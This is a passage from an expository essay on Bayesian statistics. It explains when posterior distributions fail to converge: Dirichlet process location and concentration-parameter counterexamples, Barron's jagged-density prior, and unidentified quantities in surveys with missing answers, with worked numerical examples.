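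Adding a central peak does not correct the agent's estimate if the peak contains little probability. Suppose 5% of the errors fall in a very narrow peak at 0 and 47.5% in somewhat wider peaks at each of −2 and +2. The central peak is the tallest if it is less than about a tenth as wide as the others. The best centres under the Cauchy likelihood are about ±1.67. The log likelihood of the true centre falls below theirs by about 0.144 per observation, so after 100 observations its likelihood is nearly 2 million times smaller. The midpoints don't help either, because they cluster near −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where the same Cauchy product is exponentially smaller than at ±1.67.

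### Why chance picks the side

By symmetry, +g and −g fit equally well on average, but an observed sample is rarely perfectly balanced, and the likelihood magnifies any imbalance. In the two-point calculation, each observation at +2 adds 2.63 to the log odds of a centre at +1.73 against one at −1.73, and each observation at −2 subtracts the same amount. Chance alone can easily put 55 of 100 observations at +2. That surplus of 10 gives odds of more than 200 billion to one in favour of +1.73, which makes the agent practically certain.

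The surplus typically grows like the square root of n, while the handicap of the true centre grows in proportion to n. More data therefore makes the agent more confident about the side and more confident that the truth is not in the middle. The probability of an exact tie is about 8% after 100 observations and 0.8% after 10,000. Because the surplus is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often, the preferred side keeps changing, at longer and longer intervals, and the posterior never settles.

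Doob's theorem does not rule this out, because the agent's prior gives probability zero to continuous error distributions.

### When the estimate is consistent

The estimate fails only when the guessed curve and the true density are both unfavourable. Diaconis and Freedman report that the Cauchy-based estimate is consistent whenever the true density rises to a single peak and then falls. They also report consistency for every symmetric density of the kind considered here if the guessed curve is log-concave, meaning that minus its logarithm is convex, as it is for the normal curve. The average loss is then a symmetric convex function, so it cannot be lower on either side of the centre than at the centre.

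Student's t-distributions all fail, however, including those that look almost normal. For a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom and two-point errors of ±a, the best centres are ±√(a² − ν) once a² exceeds ν. With 30 degrees of freedom, this happens only when the errors are larger than about 5.5, so whether the agent succeeds depends on the curve's far tails.

Guessing a normal curve instead does not always solve the problem. It replaces the Cauchy part of the estimate with a normal part, which is nearly the sample mean, and the sample mean does not converge if the errors are Cauchy. Hani Doss did similar calculations for other tail-free priors, and Diaconis and Freedman summarise his results as roughly parallel to theirs. They add that it does not seem possible to find a consistent prior concentrated near the normal model.

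### The published discussion

The journal printed eleven comments with the paper, and a rejoinder. Cosma Shalizi's annotated reading list, *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008), recommends the exchange partly for the "academic snark" of the reply. In the first comment, Andrew Barron blamed the Dirichlet process, arguing that it is a poor prior because, once the agent averages over it, the data have an exponentially smaller likelihood than under every model that draws the observations independently from a fixed density. The tiny probability of seeing no repeats illustrates the problem. The agent's whole model fits the data badly, but Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses inside the model.

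Diaconis and Freedman also answer the objection that the counterexample is unfair because the Dirichlet process gives probability one to discrete distributions, while the troublesome density is continuous. They reply that the density is in the prior's support, since the prior gives positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of it. More broadly, they argue that the prior gives probability zero to any particular distribution, so after a failure someone can always find a feature that separates the true distribution from a set to which the prior gave probability one.

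The broader reply weakens the objection that the prior gave the truth probability zero, but doesn't fully answer it. The KL divergence of a discrete distribution from a continuous truth is infinite, so this prior violates Schwartz's condition at every continuous density. A prior on symmetric densities that met the condition would find the centre, because the posterior would concentrate near the true distribution of the observations and a symmetric distribution has only one centre. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) built on this idea in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, proving consistency in a stricter sense of closeness when the prior also puts little probability near very rough densities.

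Another reply is that the split posterior is reasonable. Yao had used a similar example, with half the data near −10 and half near 10, to ask how a posterior could fail to reflect the two groups. He considers the normal guess the pitfall, because it places the centre where there are no data. That is a fair point if the aim is to describe two groups with one curve, but it does not help the agent in the 1986 model, who has assumed that the errors are symmetric about a single centre and wants to find it.

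Diaconis and Freedman argue that with many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have", contrary to the usual reply that data will swamp the prior. They expected similar trouble in large finite samples, but gave limiting results because the finite case was hard to quantify. They also thought that small changes to a prior could improve it greatly.

### Regression with many possible causes

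Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, studied a different problem with many unknowns. Each subject has an infinite list of yes-or-no characteristics and a response equal to some function f of that list plus standard normal noise. The agent doesn't know how many characteristics matter, so it gives a weight to each theory k. Under theory k, only the first k characteristics matter, and f has 2^k separate values. At stage n there are 2^n subjects, one for each pattern of the first n characteristics.

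If the agent gives each of those values an independent standard normal prior, the posterior is consistent for every square-integrable f. When only finitely many characteristics matter, the agent also learns that no more than the right number matter, provided it gave that number positive weight. With flat priors, which spread weight evenly over the whole real line and so have infinite total weight, the posterior is inconsistent for every f, even if the weight on theory k falls as fast as 1/k!.

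The difference comes from theory n at stage n, which has one free value for every subject and can fit any data. Normal priors penalize this flexibility. If f is zero everywhere, for example, theory n predicts each response with variance 2 when the actual variance is 1, and it loses about 0.097 log units per subject to the truth, or 99 for 1,024 subjects. With flat priors, theory n gives every possible response a density of exactly 1. The true function gives an average log density of −1.42, so theory n gains an average of 1.42 log units per subject over the truth. To offset this at 1,024 subjects, theories 10 and above would need a total prior weight below about 10^−631.

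Proper priors can also fail when the responses are yes or no. Diaconis and Freedman had earlier considered subjects whose responses are tosses of a fair coin, with a uniform prior on every unknown chance. At stage n, theory n gives each subject a separate unknown chance. A single toss of a coin with a uniformly random bias is indistinguishable from a fair toss, so theory n predicts the data as well as if it knew the coin was fair. Theory 0, which is true, gives everybody the same unknown bias, and it assigns the data a somewhat lower probability because it doesn't know that bias. With about a million subjects (n = 20), the data favour theory 20 by roughly 800 to 1. If the prior weight on theory k is proportional to 1/(k + 1)², a seemingly harmless way to favour simple theories, that is enough to put theory 20 ahead of the truth, and theory n's lead grows with n. Weights of 1/2^k also look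 harmless, and they fall fast enough to prevent this.

### Consistency as agreement between Bayesians

A subjective Bayesian can object to consistency as a standard because, for followers of Bruno de Finetti and Savage, probabilities are degrees of belief and there is no "true parameter" for the posterior to converge to. Diaconis and Freedman, one of whom was a subjectivist, answered by restating consistency as a claim about two agents' beliefs.

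Suppose that parameters are similar exactly when they imply similar distributions of the data. Diaconis and Freedman's theorem then says that a prior is consistent if and only if every other Bayesian, whatever their prior, is certain that their forecasts will merge with those of the prior's holder. Merging is weaker here than in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because the forecasts need only become indistinguishable for bets whose payoffs are bounded and vary continuously with the future observations. But the two agents need not begin by ruling out the same events, which matters because two Dirichlet priors usually rule out different events.

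In outline, the proof first supposes that the first agent's prior is consistent at every parameter. The second agent is then certain that the first will find the truth. By Doob's theorem, the second agent is also certain that it will find the truth itself, so it expects the two to agree. For the converse, suppose the second agent is certain of one particular parameter. The first agent can come to agree only by converging on that parameter, and this must hold for every parameter the second agent might have picked.

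The three-peaked example shows a failure to merge. When the agent settles on a centre near +1.67, it believes the errors are symmetric about that point, so it mirrors the observations around it. About 47.5% of the observations are near −2, and their mirror image is near 5.3. After thousands of observations, the agent still forecasts that nearly a quarter of future ones will fall near 5.3, where none has fallen. A colleague who knew the error density would be certain in advance that the agent would never come to agree with them.

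Diaconis and Freedman also recommend a check that a subjectivist can carry out alone, which they call the "what if" method and trace to I. J. Good. Before using a prior, the statistician invents some data, computes the posterior and asks whether it is an acceptable opinion after seeing such data. If it isn't, the prior needs changing. The most informative data sets to invent are those for which small changes in the prior can cause large changes in the posterior. For one observation with a standard normal error and a normal prior of variance 1, the posterior can move up to 1.4 times as far as the prior if the observation equals the prior mean, and more than 11,000 times as far if it is six units away. With Dalal's prior, invented data from the three-peaked density would reveal the jumping estimate at once, but only if the statistician thought to try such a density.

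## A Dirichlet process of unknown concentration: a guess that keeps its weight for ever

The location counterexample depends on an unknown centre, a symmetry assumption and an awkward error density. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) shows that a prior with full support can lead to inconsistency without any of these. The agent wants to learn the distribution of its observations. It has a guess, H, but isn't sure how far to trust it, so it also puts a prior on the degree of trust.

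### A weighted average of guess and data

The degree of trust is the concentration parameter of a Dirichlet process, the number M in the location example, which Linero writes as α. For any set A of possible values, the agent's prior for the chance of A has mean H(A) and variance H(A)(1 − H(A)) / (α + 1), so a larger α keeps the true distribution closer to the guess. As in the location example, the estimate after n observations averages the guess and the data:

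estimate = [α / (α + n)] × guess + [n / (α + n)] × observed frequencies

Suppose the agent guesses that half of all journeys on a bus route take under 20 minutes, when in fact 20% do. If α is fixed at 10 and the agent times 1,000 journeys, of which 200 take under 20 minutes, its estimate is 205 / 1,010, or 20.3%. The guess counts for only ten journeys, so it soon stops mattering. But the guess can keep its weight when the agent has to learn α from the same data.

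### Why data without repeats raise α

The agent again expects exact repeats, and after j observations it gives a new value a probability of only α / (α + j). If the stopwatch is precise enough, no two journeys ever take the same time. The probability of n observations without a repeat is

Lₙ(α) = [α / α] × [α / (α + 1)] × … × [α / (α + n − 1)]

This product increases with α. For 100 observations, it is negligible when α is 10, about 0.8% when α is 1,000 and about 61% when α is 10,000. Each distinct value also contributes its density under H, but that factor doesn't depend on α, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The posterior for α is therefore proportional to its prior times Lₙ(α).

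The observed values do not appear in this formula, so the agent's posterior for α depends only on how many observations it has made. The agent set out to learn how far to trust H, yet the posterior is the same whether H fits the data almost perfectly or not at all. The lack of repeats is evidence against the whole model, but within the model it can only favour a large α, which means trusting H.

### Deriving the limit

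How far α rises depends on how fast the prior density falls as α grows. An exponential prior, for example, has density proportional to exp(−cα) and mean 1/c. After 100 observations with c = 1, raising α from 10 to 46 makes the data about 10^41 times more probable and lowers the prior density by a factor of only about 10^16. Raising α from 46 to 1,000 would make the data about 10^27 times more probable but lower the prior density by a factor of more than 10^400. The posterior peaks at about 46.

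For larger samples, write α = tn, so that t is the guess's weight in units of the sample size. The logarithm of Lₙ(tn) is minus a sum of terms log(1 + j / (tn)), one for each earlier observation. Divided by n, the sum approaches an integral:

(1/n) log Lₙ(tn) → −∫₀¹ log(1 + x/t) dx = 1 − (1 + t) log(1 + 1/t)

The exponential prior contributes −ctn to the log posterior, or −ct per observation. Adding the two and setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

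1/t − log(1 + 1/t) = c

The left side falls steadily from infinity to zero as t grows, so there is exactly one solution for each c. The evidence for a large α and the prior's penalty against it both grow in proportion to n, so more data sharpens the posterior peak in α/n without moving it. α/n therefore settles at the solution t, and H keeps a weight of t / (1 + t) in the agent's estimate however much data arrives.

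For c = 1, t is about 0.47 and the guess keeps 32% of the weight. For c = 0.1, t is about 1.94 and the guess keeps 66%. With a prior mean of 100 for α (c = 0.01), the guess keeps 87%. Even with a prior mean of 0.1 (c = 10), which counts the guess as a tenth of an observation, it keeps 7%. Linero proves the same for any prior with an exponential tail, including every gamma prior, and the limit depends only on the tail's rate of decay.

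With c = 0.1, the agent timing buses ends up certain that about 40% of journeys take under 20 minutes, even though only 20% of the journeys it timed were that short. After a million journeys, the standard deviation of its posterior for this share is about 0.03 percentage points. The agent would have done better to round its times to the nearest minute, because there would then have been finitely many possible values, as with an ordinary die, and the guess would have faded.

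### Lighter and heavier tails

The log density of a half-normal prior (the right half of a normal curve centred at zero) falls in proportion to α², faster than the evidence for a large α rises. The most probable α therefore grows only like the square root of n, and the posterior converges to the true distribution. The log density of a half-Cauchy prior falls so slowly that the most probable α grows like n²/4, and the posterior converges to H, as if the agent had never collected any data. The table gives the weight of the guess at the most probable α, for priors of comparable scale.

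| What the agent assumes about α | 100 observations | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 10 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0 |
| Half-normal, scale 10 | 39% | 8% | 1% | 0 |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 10 | 96% | 99.96% | over 99.99% | 100% |

Statisticians often use heavy-tailed priors to avoid committing to a value for an unknown scale, but here the least committal prior on α makes the agent completely dogmatic about H. Under the half-normal prior the guess does lose weight, but so slowly that after 10,000 observations it still has about 80 times the weight it would have if α were known to be 10.

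Parts of this result are old. Freedman and Diaconis showed in 1983 that the posterior is consistent for discrete data if the prior rules out every α above some finite bound, and they said that the argument extended easily to continuous data. If α cannot exceed 50, for example, the guess counts for at most 50 observations. In 1992 Ferguson, Phadia and Tiwari described the opposite extreme, a prior that gives probability one half to an ordinary Dirichlet process and one half to H being exactly right. Repeats are impossible under exact H, so each value not seen before favours H. If α is 10 in the Dirichlet half, the odds on H are about 33 to 1 after ten distinct values and above 10^70 to 1 after a hundred, whatever the true distribution. Linero credits both papers and adds the priors between these extremes that put no upper bound on α, under which the posterior can converge to a mixture of the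 truth and the guess.

The Pitman–Yor process, a relative of the Dirichlet process, has a similar defect even when all its settings are fixed. It adds a second number σ, between 0 and 1, which makes new values more likely. Statisticians use it when they expect many distinct types, as in genetics or in estimating the chance of meeting a new species. If all n observations so far have been distinct, the next one is a fresh draw from the guess with probability (α + σn) / (α + n), which tends to σ as n grows. Franssen and van der Vaart (2021), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type*, report that for continuous data the posterior converges to a mixture that gives the guess weight σ and the truth weight 1 − σ. They find that putting a prior on σ does not remove the inconsistency.

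Discrete data remove the inconsistency, but the posterior may still be overconfident. Franssen and van der Vaart show that if the probability of the j-th most common type falls in proportion to 1/j² or more slowly, the pull towards the guess shrinks too slowly relative to the posterior's spread. The agent's stated margins of error can then miss the truth far more often than they should. This pull can be calculated from the data, so they propose subtracting it.

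### How the mistake gets made

Linero came across this problem as a reviewer. An analyst had many groups of observations, each with its own unknown distribution, and gave every distribution a Dirichlet process prior centred on a common parametric family. To "express ignorance" about how much weight to give the family, the analyst put a prior on the concentration parameter α.

With continuous data, α responds to the lack of repeated values instead of to the differences between groups. The analyst hoped it would control how strongly the groups' distributions are pulled together, which was a natural idea because a similar method works well for group means. When each group has an unknown mean and these means follow a normal distribution, the data show how much the means vary, and a Bayesian can learn from this how strongly to pull each group's estimate towards the overall average.

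Linero suggests learning α from the data without using Bayes' rule. For each trial value of α, the statistician leaves out one observation at a time, predicts it from the guess and the other observations, and scores the prediction by the squared gap between the predicted cumulative curve and a step at the observed value. The statistician then uses the α with the best total score. This choice depends on how well the guess fits, because a wrong guess with a large weight predicts badly. A light-tailed prior on α is another option that stays within Bayes' rule, but the resulting α still doesn't measure the quality of the guess.

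A third remedy is to change the model to a Dirichlet process mixture, in which the process generates the centres of smooth curves and the observations scatter around them. The observations then never repeat even when centres do, so the lack of repeats is no longer evidence for a large α. Linero notes that these models avoid this inconsistency but are harder to fit and have more settings to choose.

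In such a mixture, a prior on α can even repair a different failure. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) studies whether the posterior finds the right number of clusters when that number is fixed. With α fixed it does not, even if the clusters do not overlap at all. A suitable prior on α restores consistency when the clusters are fully separated. So it matters what we can learn about α from the data. A few clusters among many observations are evidence for a small α, whereas a sample with no repeats is evidence for a large one.

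### Barron's counterexample

Linero finds that people who know of the Diaconis–Freedman examples tend to assume that inconsistency happens only in contrived cases. The best evidence for that assumption concerns priors that meet Schwartz's condition on KL neighbourhoods. With such a prior, the posterior always converges to the true probability of any ordinary interval. It may still not converge to the true density, the curve whose area gives those probabilities, because a very jagged curve can have nearly the same area as a smooth one over every interval. Statisticians usually measure the difference between densities f and g by the Hellinger distance, the square root of ∫(√f − √g)², which stays large for such a pair.

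Andrew Barron built a prior that meets Schwartz's condition and fails in this stricter sense. He described it in a 1988 technical report and published it with colleagues in 1999. The observations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true density is 1 everywhere. Half of the prior goes to smooth densities indexed by a number θ between 0 and 1, whose KL divergence from the truth is exactly θ. The prior density of θ is proportional to exp(−1/θ), which is positive but extremely small near zero. The other half goes to jagged densities. For each whole number N, the interval is divided into 2N² equal cells, and each jagged density equals 2 on half of the cells and 0 on the rest. The total weight for each N is proportional to 1/N², shared equally among all the choices of cells.

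If all n observations fall in a jagged density's chosen cells, their likelihood is 2^n under that density and 1 under the true one. When the cells are fine enough to separate the observations, about one jagged density in 2^n fits in this way, so the average likelihood over the jagged densities is about 1. Their contribution is therefore about the prior weight of the fine divisions, which falls only like 1/n. The smooth half contributes less. The log-likelihood of a smooth density with a given θ is lower than that of the true density by about θ per observation, so its contribution is roughly exp(−1/θ − nθ), which is at most exp(−2√n).

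After 100 observations, the average likelihood is on the order of 1 in 100 for the jagged half, but below 2 in 100 million for the smooth half whenever the sample leans slightly towards the low end. Barron and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the jagged densities comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. The agent becomes convinced that half of the interval is empty. About half the time, the next observation falls in a supposedly empty cell, and the agent moves to other jagged densities that fit.

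### Does an inconsistent prior have to know the truth?

Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, observe that this is still the only known failure of its kind under Schwartz's condition, and they try to explain why. They first show that Barron's prior is consistent at every density in his model except the uniform one. The average of the jagged densities is exactly uniform, so the jagged half of the prior keeps substantial posterior weight only if the true density is uniform too.

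Bariletto and Walker's general argument starts by supposing that the posterior repeatedly puts a fixed share of its mass on densities whose likelihood exceeds that of the true density by a factor of about exp(γn), with γ > 0. If the data come from the true density, the prior-weighted average of such factors cannot grow exponentially, so these densities can have a prior probability of at most about exp(−γn). Schwartz's condition implies that the average over all densities does not shrink exponentially either, so to keep their share of the posterior, these densities need a prior probability of at least about exp(−γn). Their prior probability must therefore shrink at the same rate γ at which their likelihood advantage grows, as it does under Barron's prior with γ = log 2. Bariletto and Walker prove that every Hellinger inconsistency requires this match, provided the posterior eventually stays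 on densities whose likelihood advantage over the truth is below some fixed exponential rate.

They conclude that a statistician could produce such a match only by knowing the true density and designing the prior around it. The theorem proves only that the match is necessary. The claim that nobody would achieve it by accident is a judgement, though a plausible one, since no second example has turned up in more than three decades. Their other test case supports the same conclusion. For the family of densities proportional to 1 + cos(θx) on the unit interval, any prior with full support is consistent at every positive θ. Inconsistency is possible only at the uniform density, which the rapidly oscillating members resemble, and very mild conditions on the prior's tail rule it out. They leave open the question of models without the bound on likelihood advantages, and name nonparametric mixtures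 as a case of interest.

None of this protects the agent with an unknown α. Its prior violates Schwartz's condition at every continuous truth, as the Dirichlet prior in the location example did, and the lower bound in Bariletto and Walker's argument then fails too. Under the exponential prior with c = 1, the probability of seeing no repeats shrinks like exp(−1.15n), and is about one in 10^48 for 100 observations. The failure also doesn't require a careful match between prior and truth. Barron's prior is inconsistent at a single density, and even there his agent gets the probability of every interval right. With an exponential or heavier tail on α, the posterior is wrong for every continuous distribution other than H, and the errors affect simple questions such as how many buses take under 20 minutes.

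Since the failure doesn't depend on an unlucky true distribution, the "what if" method that Diaconis and Freedman recommend would expose it with almost any invented data. If α is 1, the prior mean when c = 1, the agent expects only about five distinct journey times among 100 journeys, with repeated times matching to the last decimal place. Nobody who has timed buses would believe that, and one sample simulated from the prior would reveal it.

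## A survey with missing answers: a quantity the data cannot reach

A better prior would have fixed each of the failures described so far, but no prior can do the same when the data have the same distribution whatever the value of the quantity being estimated. Surveys with missing answers are a common example.

Suppose a council will build a library if more than 60% of residents want one. It posts a questionnaire to residents chosen at random. Of these, 70% reply, and 60% of those who reply say yes. Let q be the share who would say yes among the people who don't reply. The share of all residents in favour is then

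0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × q = 0.42 + 0.3q

The council can estimate the response rate (70%) and the share of respondents in favour (60%) as precisely as it likes by posting more questionnaires. But it learns nothing about q, because q describes people who never answer. Even with unlimited data, the overall share in favour could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.72.

Two agents advise the council, and both regard q as unrelated to the replies. One has a uniform prior on q, with a mean of 0.5, so its estimate of the share in favour tends to 0.57 and it advises against building. The other thinks that people too busy to reply are mostly parents who would love a library, so its prior is Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 0.9. Its estimate tends to 0.69, and it advises building. In coin tossing, real tosses eventually outnumber the imaginary ones in a Beta prior, but this survey provides no observations of q, so ten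 imaginary ones are enough to keep the agents on opposite sides of the threshold however many replies come in.

### Identified, partly identified and unidentified

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) give the general definitions in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*. Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if every possible data set has the same probability under both. The identified set of a quantity contains every value compatible with the true distribution of the data. If that set is a single point, as it is for a coin's bias, the quantity is identified. The share of residents in favour is only partially identified, since its identified set runs from 0.42 to 0.72. The identified set of q is the full range from 0 to 1.

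In *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, Gustafson (2020) analyzes a real HIV survey of 787 people, with 699 negative tests, 52 positive tests and 36 missing results. Depending on the missing results, between 6.6% and 11.2% of the sample had HIV. Gustafson starts with a uniform prior over the four combinations of positive or negative and observed or missing. The posterior for the proportion of positives among the missing is then uniform whatever the data, and the estimated prevalence is 9.1%. If he instead assumes that results are missing at random, meaning that whether a result is missing does not depend on what it is, the estimate is 7.0% and its error shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

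The missing-at-random assumption is untestable, yet when Gustafson compared the two models by Bayes' rule, the data favoured it by 3.7 to 1. The preference comes from the models' priors on the missing rate, not from evidence about the missing people's HIV status. The other model's uniform prior over four combinations implies that about half of all results will probably be missing, whereas the missing-at-random model's prior treats every missing rate as equally likely. Only 4.6% were missing, and the missing-at-random model gave that rate a higher probability. In a large survey with 30% missing, the same priors would favour the other model by about 1.26 to 1. If both models had the same prior for everything the data can reveal, the data would never change the odds between them.

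### Deriving the limit

Let φ stand for everything that affects the distribution of the data, and λ for what does not. In the library survey, φ consists of the reply rate and the share of yes among those who reply, and λ is q. Bayes' rule gives

P(φ, λ | data) ∝ P(data | φ) × P(φ) × P(λ | φ)

The likelihood doesn't contain λ, so once φ is fixed the data cannot change the probabilities of λ: P(λ | φ, data) = P(λ | φ). Averaging over what the agent still doesn't know about φ gives

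P(λ | data) = ∫ P(λ | φ) P(φ | data) dφ

As data accumulate, the posterior for φ concentrates at its true value φ₀. If P(λ | φ) varies continuously with φ near φ₀, the posterior for λ tends to P(λ | φ₀), the agent's prior for λ conditional on φ₀. The data determine only which value of φ to condition on.

The averaging formula holds for samples of any size. Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2011), in *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, credit it to Dale Poirier. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (1998), Poirier argued that a Bayesian can always analyse an unidentified model if the prior is proper (its total probability is one). But there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because some quantity will have the same posterior as prior. Improper priors are riskier. If an agent spread infinite weight evenly over every possible value of the log odds of q, the total weight would still be infinite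 after any number of replies, so the agent would never get a usable posterior for q.

### What an agent can learn indirectly

If λ and φ are correlated in the prior, learning about φ also changes the agent's beliefs about λ. Suppose one agent is sure that people who don't reply are less keen on the library than people who do. Before the survey, it considers every share of yes among repliers equally likely and, given that share, every lower value of q equally likely. When it learns that 60% of repliers say yes, it rules out every q above 0.6, and its mean for q rises from 0.25 to 0.30. A second agent is sure that people who don't reply are keener, and considers every value of q above the repliers' share equally likely. Its mean rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

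Both agents have learned something about the people who never answered, but their estimates of q are as far apart as before. As Poirier described, the data also still leave the distribution of some quantity unchanged, though it is less obvious which one. For the agent that thinks non-repliers are less keen, it is the ratio of q to the repliers' share, which has the same uniform distribution before and after the survey.

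| Prior belief about q | Limit of the estimated share in favour | Limiting probability that the share exceeds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, unrelated to the replies | 0.57 | 40% |
| Beta(9, 1), unrelated to the replies | 0.69 | 99% |
| Uniform below the repliers' share | 0.51 | 0% |
| Uniform above the repliers' share | 0.66 | 100% |

A strong enough link in the prior can make the agent certain of an unidentified quantity. Suppose the council surveys many towns, and the agent assumes that q is the same in all of them and that each town's share of yes among repliers scatters around q. As the number of towns grows, the average of those shares settles, and the agent becomes certain that q equals that average. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show more generally that a prior can make a parameter identified for a Bayesian when the likelihood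 alone does not identify it. But in this example, all the information about q comes from the assumed link. If the share of yes is 20 points higher among repliers than among other people in every town, the agent will become certain of a number that is 20 points too high.

Indirect learning also makes unidentified quantities hard to spot. Koop and colleagues say that macroeconomists often plot the prior and posterior of each parameter and treat a difference between them as a sign that the data were informative. But the difference may come entirely from the parameter's link with other parameters. As a safer check, they propose simulating larger and larger data sets and watching the posterior's precision (the inverse of its variance), which grows in proportion to the sample size only for identified parameters. With a uniform prior on q, the posterior standard deviation of the share in favour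 is about 9.7 percentage points after 100 questionnaires and 8.7 after 10,000, and it stays there as more are added. If everybody replied, it would fall from about 5 points to 0.5 over the same range.

### Bayesian intervals that are too narrow for a frequentist

In smooth problems where every parameter is identified, a Bayesian 90% interval and a frequentist one become practically the same in large samples. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that this agreement fails under partial identification. The Bayesian highest-posterior-density interval leaves out part of the estimated identified set, while the frequentist confidence interval extends beyond both ends of that set.

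The agent with the Beta(9, 1) prior has a 90% interval from about 0.65 to 0.72, which is less than a quarter of the identified set. A frequentist wants a procedure that captures the true share in at least 90% of repeated surveys, whatever the value of q. The frequentist interval must therefore allow for every value of q and for sampling error at both ends, so after 1,000 questionnaires it runs from roughly 0.40 to 0.74.

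Both calculations are correct. If q were drawn from the agent's prior anew for each survey, the Bayesian interval would contain the true share 90% of the time. But q is fixed in this town. If it is 0.5, the true share is 0.57, and the agent's interval will miss it in almost every large survey.

### Giacomini and Kitagawa's set of priors

Giacomini and Kitagawa split the prior into P(φ), which the data can revise, and P(λ | φ), which the data cannot. They keep a single prior for φ but allow every conditional prior for λ that is compatible with φ. Applying Bayes' rule to each combination gives a set of posteriors, which they summarize by the lowest and highest probabilities the set gives to a claim. The lowest equals the posterior probability that every value in the identified set satisfies the claim, because if any value violated it, some prior could put all its weight on that value.

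After 1,000 questionnaires, the lower probability that more than 40% of residents want the library is about 90%, and it tends to 1 as more replies come in. Anyone who accepts the prior for φ must therefore give the claim at least that much probability. For the claim that more than 60% want it, the lower probability tends to 0 and the upper to 1. The set of posterior means for the share in favour converges to the identified set, the interval from 0.42 to 0.72.

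The method also measures how much of a conclusion comes from a prior that data cannot revise. Giacomini and Kitagawa compare the width of the ordinary Bayesian interval with that of an interval that holds at least 90% probability under every prior in the set. In the library survey with unlimited data, the uniform prior on q narrows the interval by 10%, and the Beta(9, 1) prior narrows it by 77%. In a standard model of how interest rates affect the economy, they found that assumptions about the signs of the effects had little identifying power on their own, so the usual Bayesian results depended largely on the unrevisable prior.

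That is useful to report, but the council still has to decide. It could choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. Suppose the value of building is proportional to the share in favour minus 0.6. Building could then lose as much as 0.18, if the share is 0.42, while not building could forgo at most 0.12, so the council wouldn't build. But this rule leads to the same decision even if the council has good reason to believe that nearly all the silent residents are parents. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, accept that a single prior and the set of all priors can both misrepresent what a researcher knows, and propose an intermediate set. The council would then have to choose how wide to make that set, which the questionnaires don't determine either.

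*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) extends parts of the classical theory of Bayesian learning to agents with this kind of doubt about how their data were collected. It does not remove the dependence on assumptions about people who never reply.

### Does an unidentified quantity matter?

In a well-known 1971 footnote, quoted by Koop and colleagues, the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley wrote that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". This is correct about calculation, because a proper prior always gives a proper posterior. A stronger claim is that a quantity with no effect on the data has no practical importance. The two advisers' forecasts have merged, so they agree about every future questionnaire, and their remaining disagreement can seem to be about nothing real.

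The economist Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953, as Koop and colleagues also report, that a policymaker often needs only some combination of the underlying parameters, and that the data may identify the combination even when they don't identify its parts. If the council only wanted to predict the replies to its next questionnaire, it could ignore q. An unidentified parameter matters only if the decision depends on it, as the decision about the library depends on q. If q is 0.5, the agent with the Beta(9, 1) prior leads the council to build a library that too few people want. If q is 0.9, the agent with the uniform prior leads it to reject a library that 69% would like.

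An unidentified quantity can also later begin to affect the data. Koop and colleagues discuss a model in which inflation depends on the output gap (how far the economy is running above or below normal) and on the inflation people expect next. If each quarter's gap depends only on the previous one, the data do not identify the separate effects of the gap and of expectations. Suppose one economist gives the gap a coefficient of 0.11 and expectations 0.9, while another chooses 0.15 and 0.5, and half of any gap persists into the next quarter. Both predict that a one-point gap will be followed by 0.10 points of extra inflation a quarter later. If a change in policy makes 90% of the gap persist, the predictions become 0.52 and 0.25 points. The economists then disagree by a factor of two about inflation they will both observe, although the old data could not distinguish between their coefficients.

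The council can instead send interviewers to people who didn't reply. Suppose half of those interviewed say yes. After 40 interviews, the estimate of the agent with the Beta(9, 1) prior falls from 0.69 to 0.594, and both agents advise against building, an agreement that a million more questionnaires would not have produced.

But the prior also affects whether anyone sends the interviewers. On the same scale of value, learning q exactly would be worth 0.024 to the agent with the uniform prior, which sees a 40% chance that its advice is wrong, but only 0.00018 to the agent with the Beta(9, 1) prior, which sees a 1% chance. If interviews cost more than 0.00018, the agent with the Beta(9, 1) prior will not pay for them, even though it has more to learn from them.

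## Two observers unsure how reliable their signals are

More questionnaires could not help the council because none of them provided information about the people who never reply. Even an endless supply of directly relevant evidence can provide only a limited amount of information about the answer when the agent doesn't know how reliable the evidence is.

Suppose a factory may be leaking a chemical into a river. Every day two residents dip a test strip in the water, and both see whether it turns red or stays white. The strips have one fixed chance of turning red if there is a leak and another if there isn't. The residents don't know either chance, because natural minerals can also turn a strip red. The suspicious resident gives a leak a prior probability of 0.6, and the trusting one gives it 0.3.

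### Deriving the limit

Let r be the long-run share of red strips. Each resident has two densities over r: fA for the case of a leak and fB for the case of no leak. After k red strips out of n, the probability of the results given a leak is an average over fA:

P(data | A) = ∫ r^k (1 − r)^(n−k) fA(r) dr

The formula for no leak has fB in place of fA. As n grows, the factor r^k (1 − r)^(n−k) becomes an ever narrower spike at the observed share of red strips. The same spike appears in both integrals, so it cancels when we divide one by the other, and only the heights of the two densities at the observed share remain. For a resident with prior p,

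P(A | data) → p fA(r) / [p fA(r) + (1 − p) fB(r)]

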